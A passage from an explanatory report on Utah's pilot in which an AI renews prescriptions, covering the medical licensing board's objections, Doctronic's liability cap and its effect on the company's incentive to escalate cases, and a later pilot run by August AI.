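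The office also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

### The medical licensing board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. They said that nobody had consulted the board before it began, and that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient for side effects, new interactions and changes of dose. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that at an earlier meeting several members had called the pilot practising medicine without a licence. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's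 situation has changed after six months. The American Medical Association also warns that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes".

The state refused to suspend the pilot, replying that several medical professionals had reviewed the plans before the launch and that a licensed physician still checked every renewal. The physician's check addresses the concern about the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later stage, when the AI will renew most prescriptions without a physician. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Oskowitz responded to such concerns by saying the AI makes more checks than a typical doctor's visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company also cites a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The 91% agreement in the pilot is more relevant, because the urgent-care cases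 were not renewals.

Smith also asked who would be liable for a harmful renewal, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Doctronic has malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But the May memorandum found that the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

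Like the robo-advisers' limits on liability, this cap weakens the incentive to escalate. Suppose a free video visit costs the company $39, the price it usually charges. If the company could lose at most $200, escalating a case would save it money only when the chance of a harmful mistake was at least 20%. If it could lose $10,000, the threshold would be about 0.4%. The office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice waiver and to stop applying the cap to renewals in the pilot. The state's later slides list updated terms among the improvements.

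In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five-member board overseeing the pilot consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors. Relations with the licensing board have since improved, and Boyd has set up a joint working group with it. In October, the state announced another renewal pilot, run by August AI. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), this pilot also checks requests against Surescripts, and a clinician reviews every refill at first. August AI will need written approval from regulators before it reduces that review.
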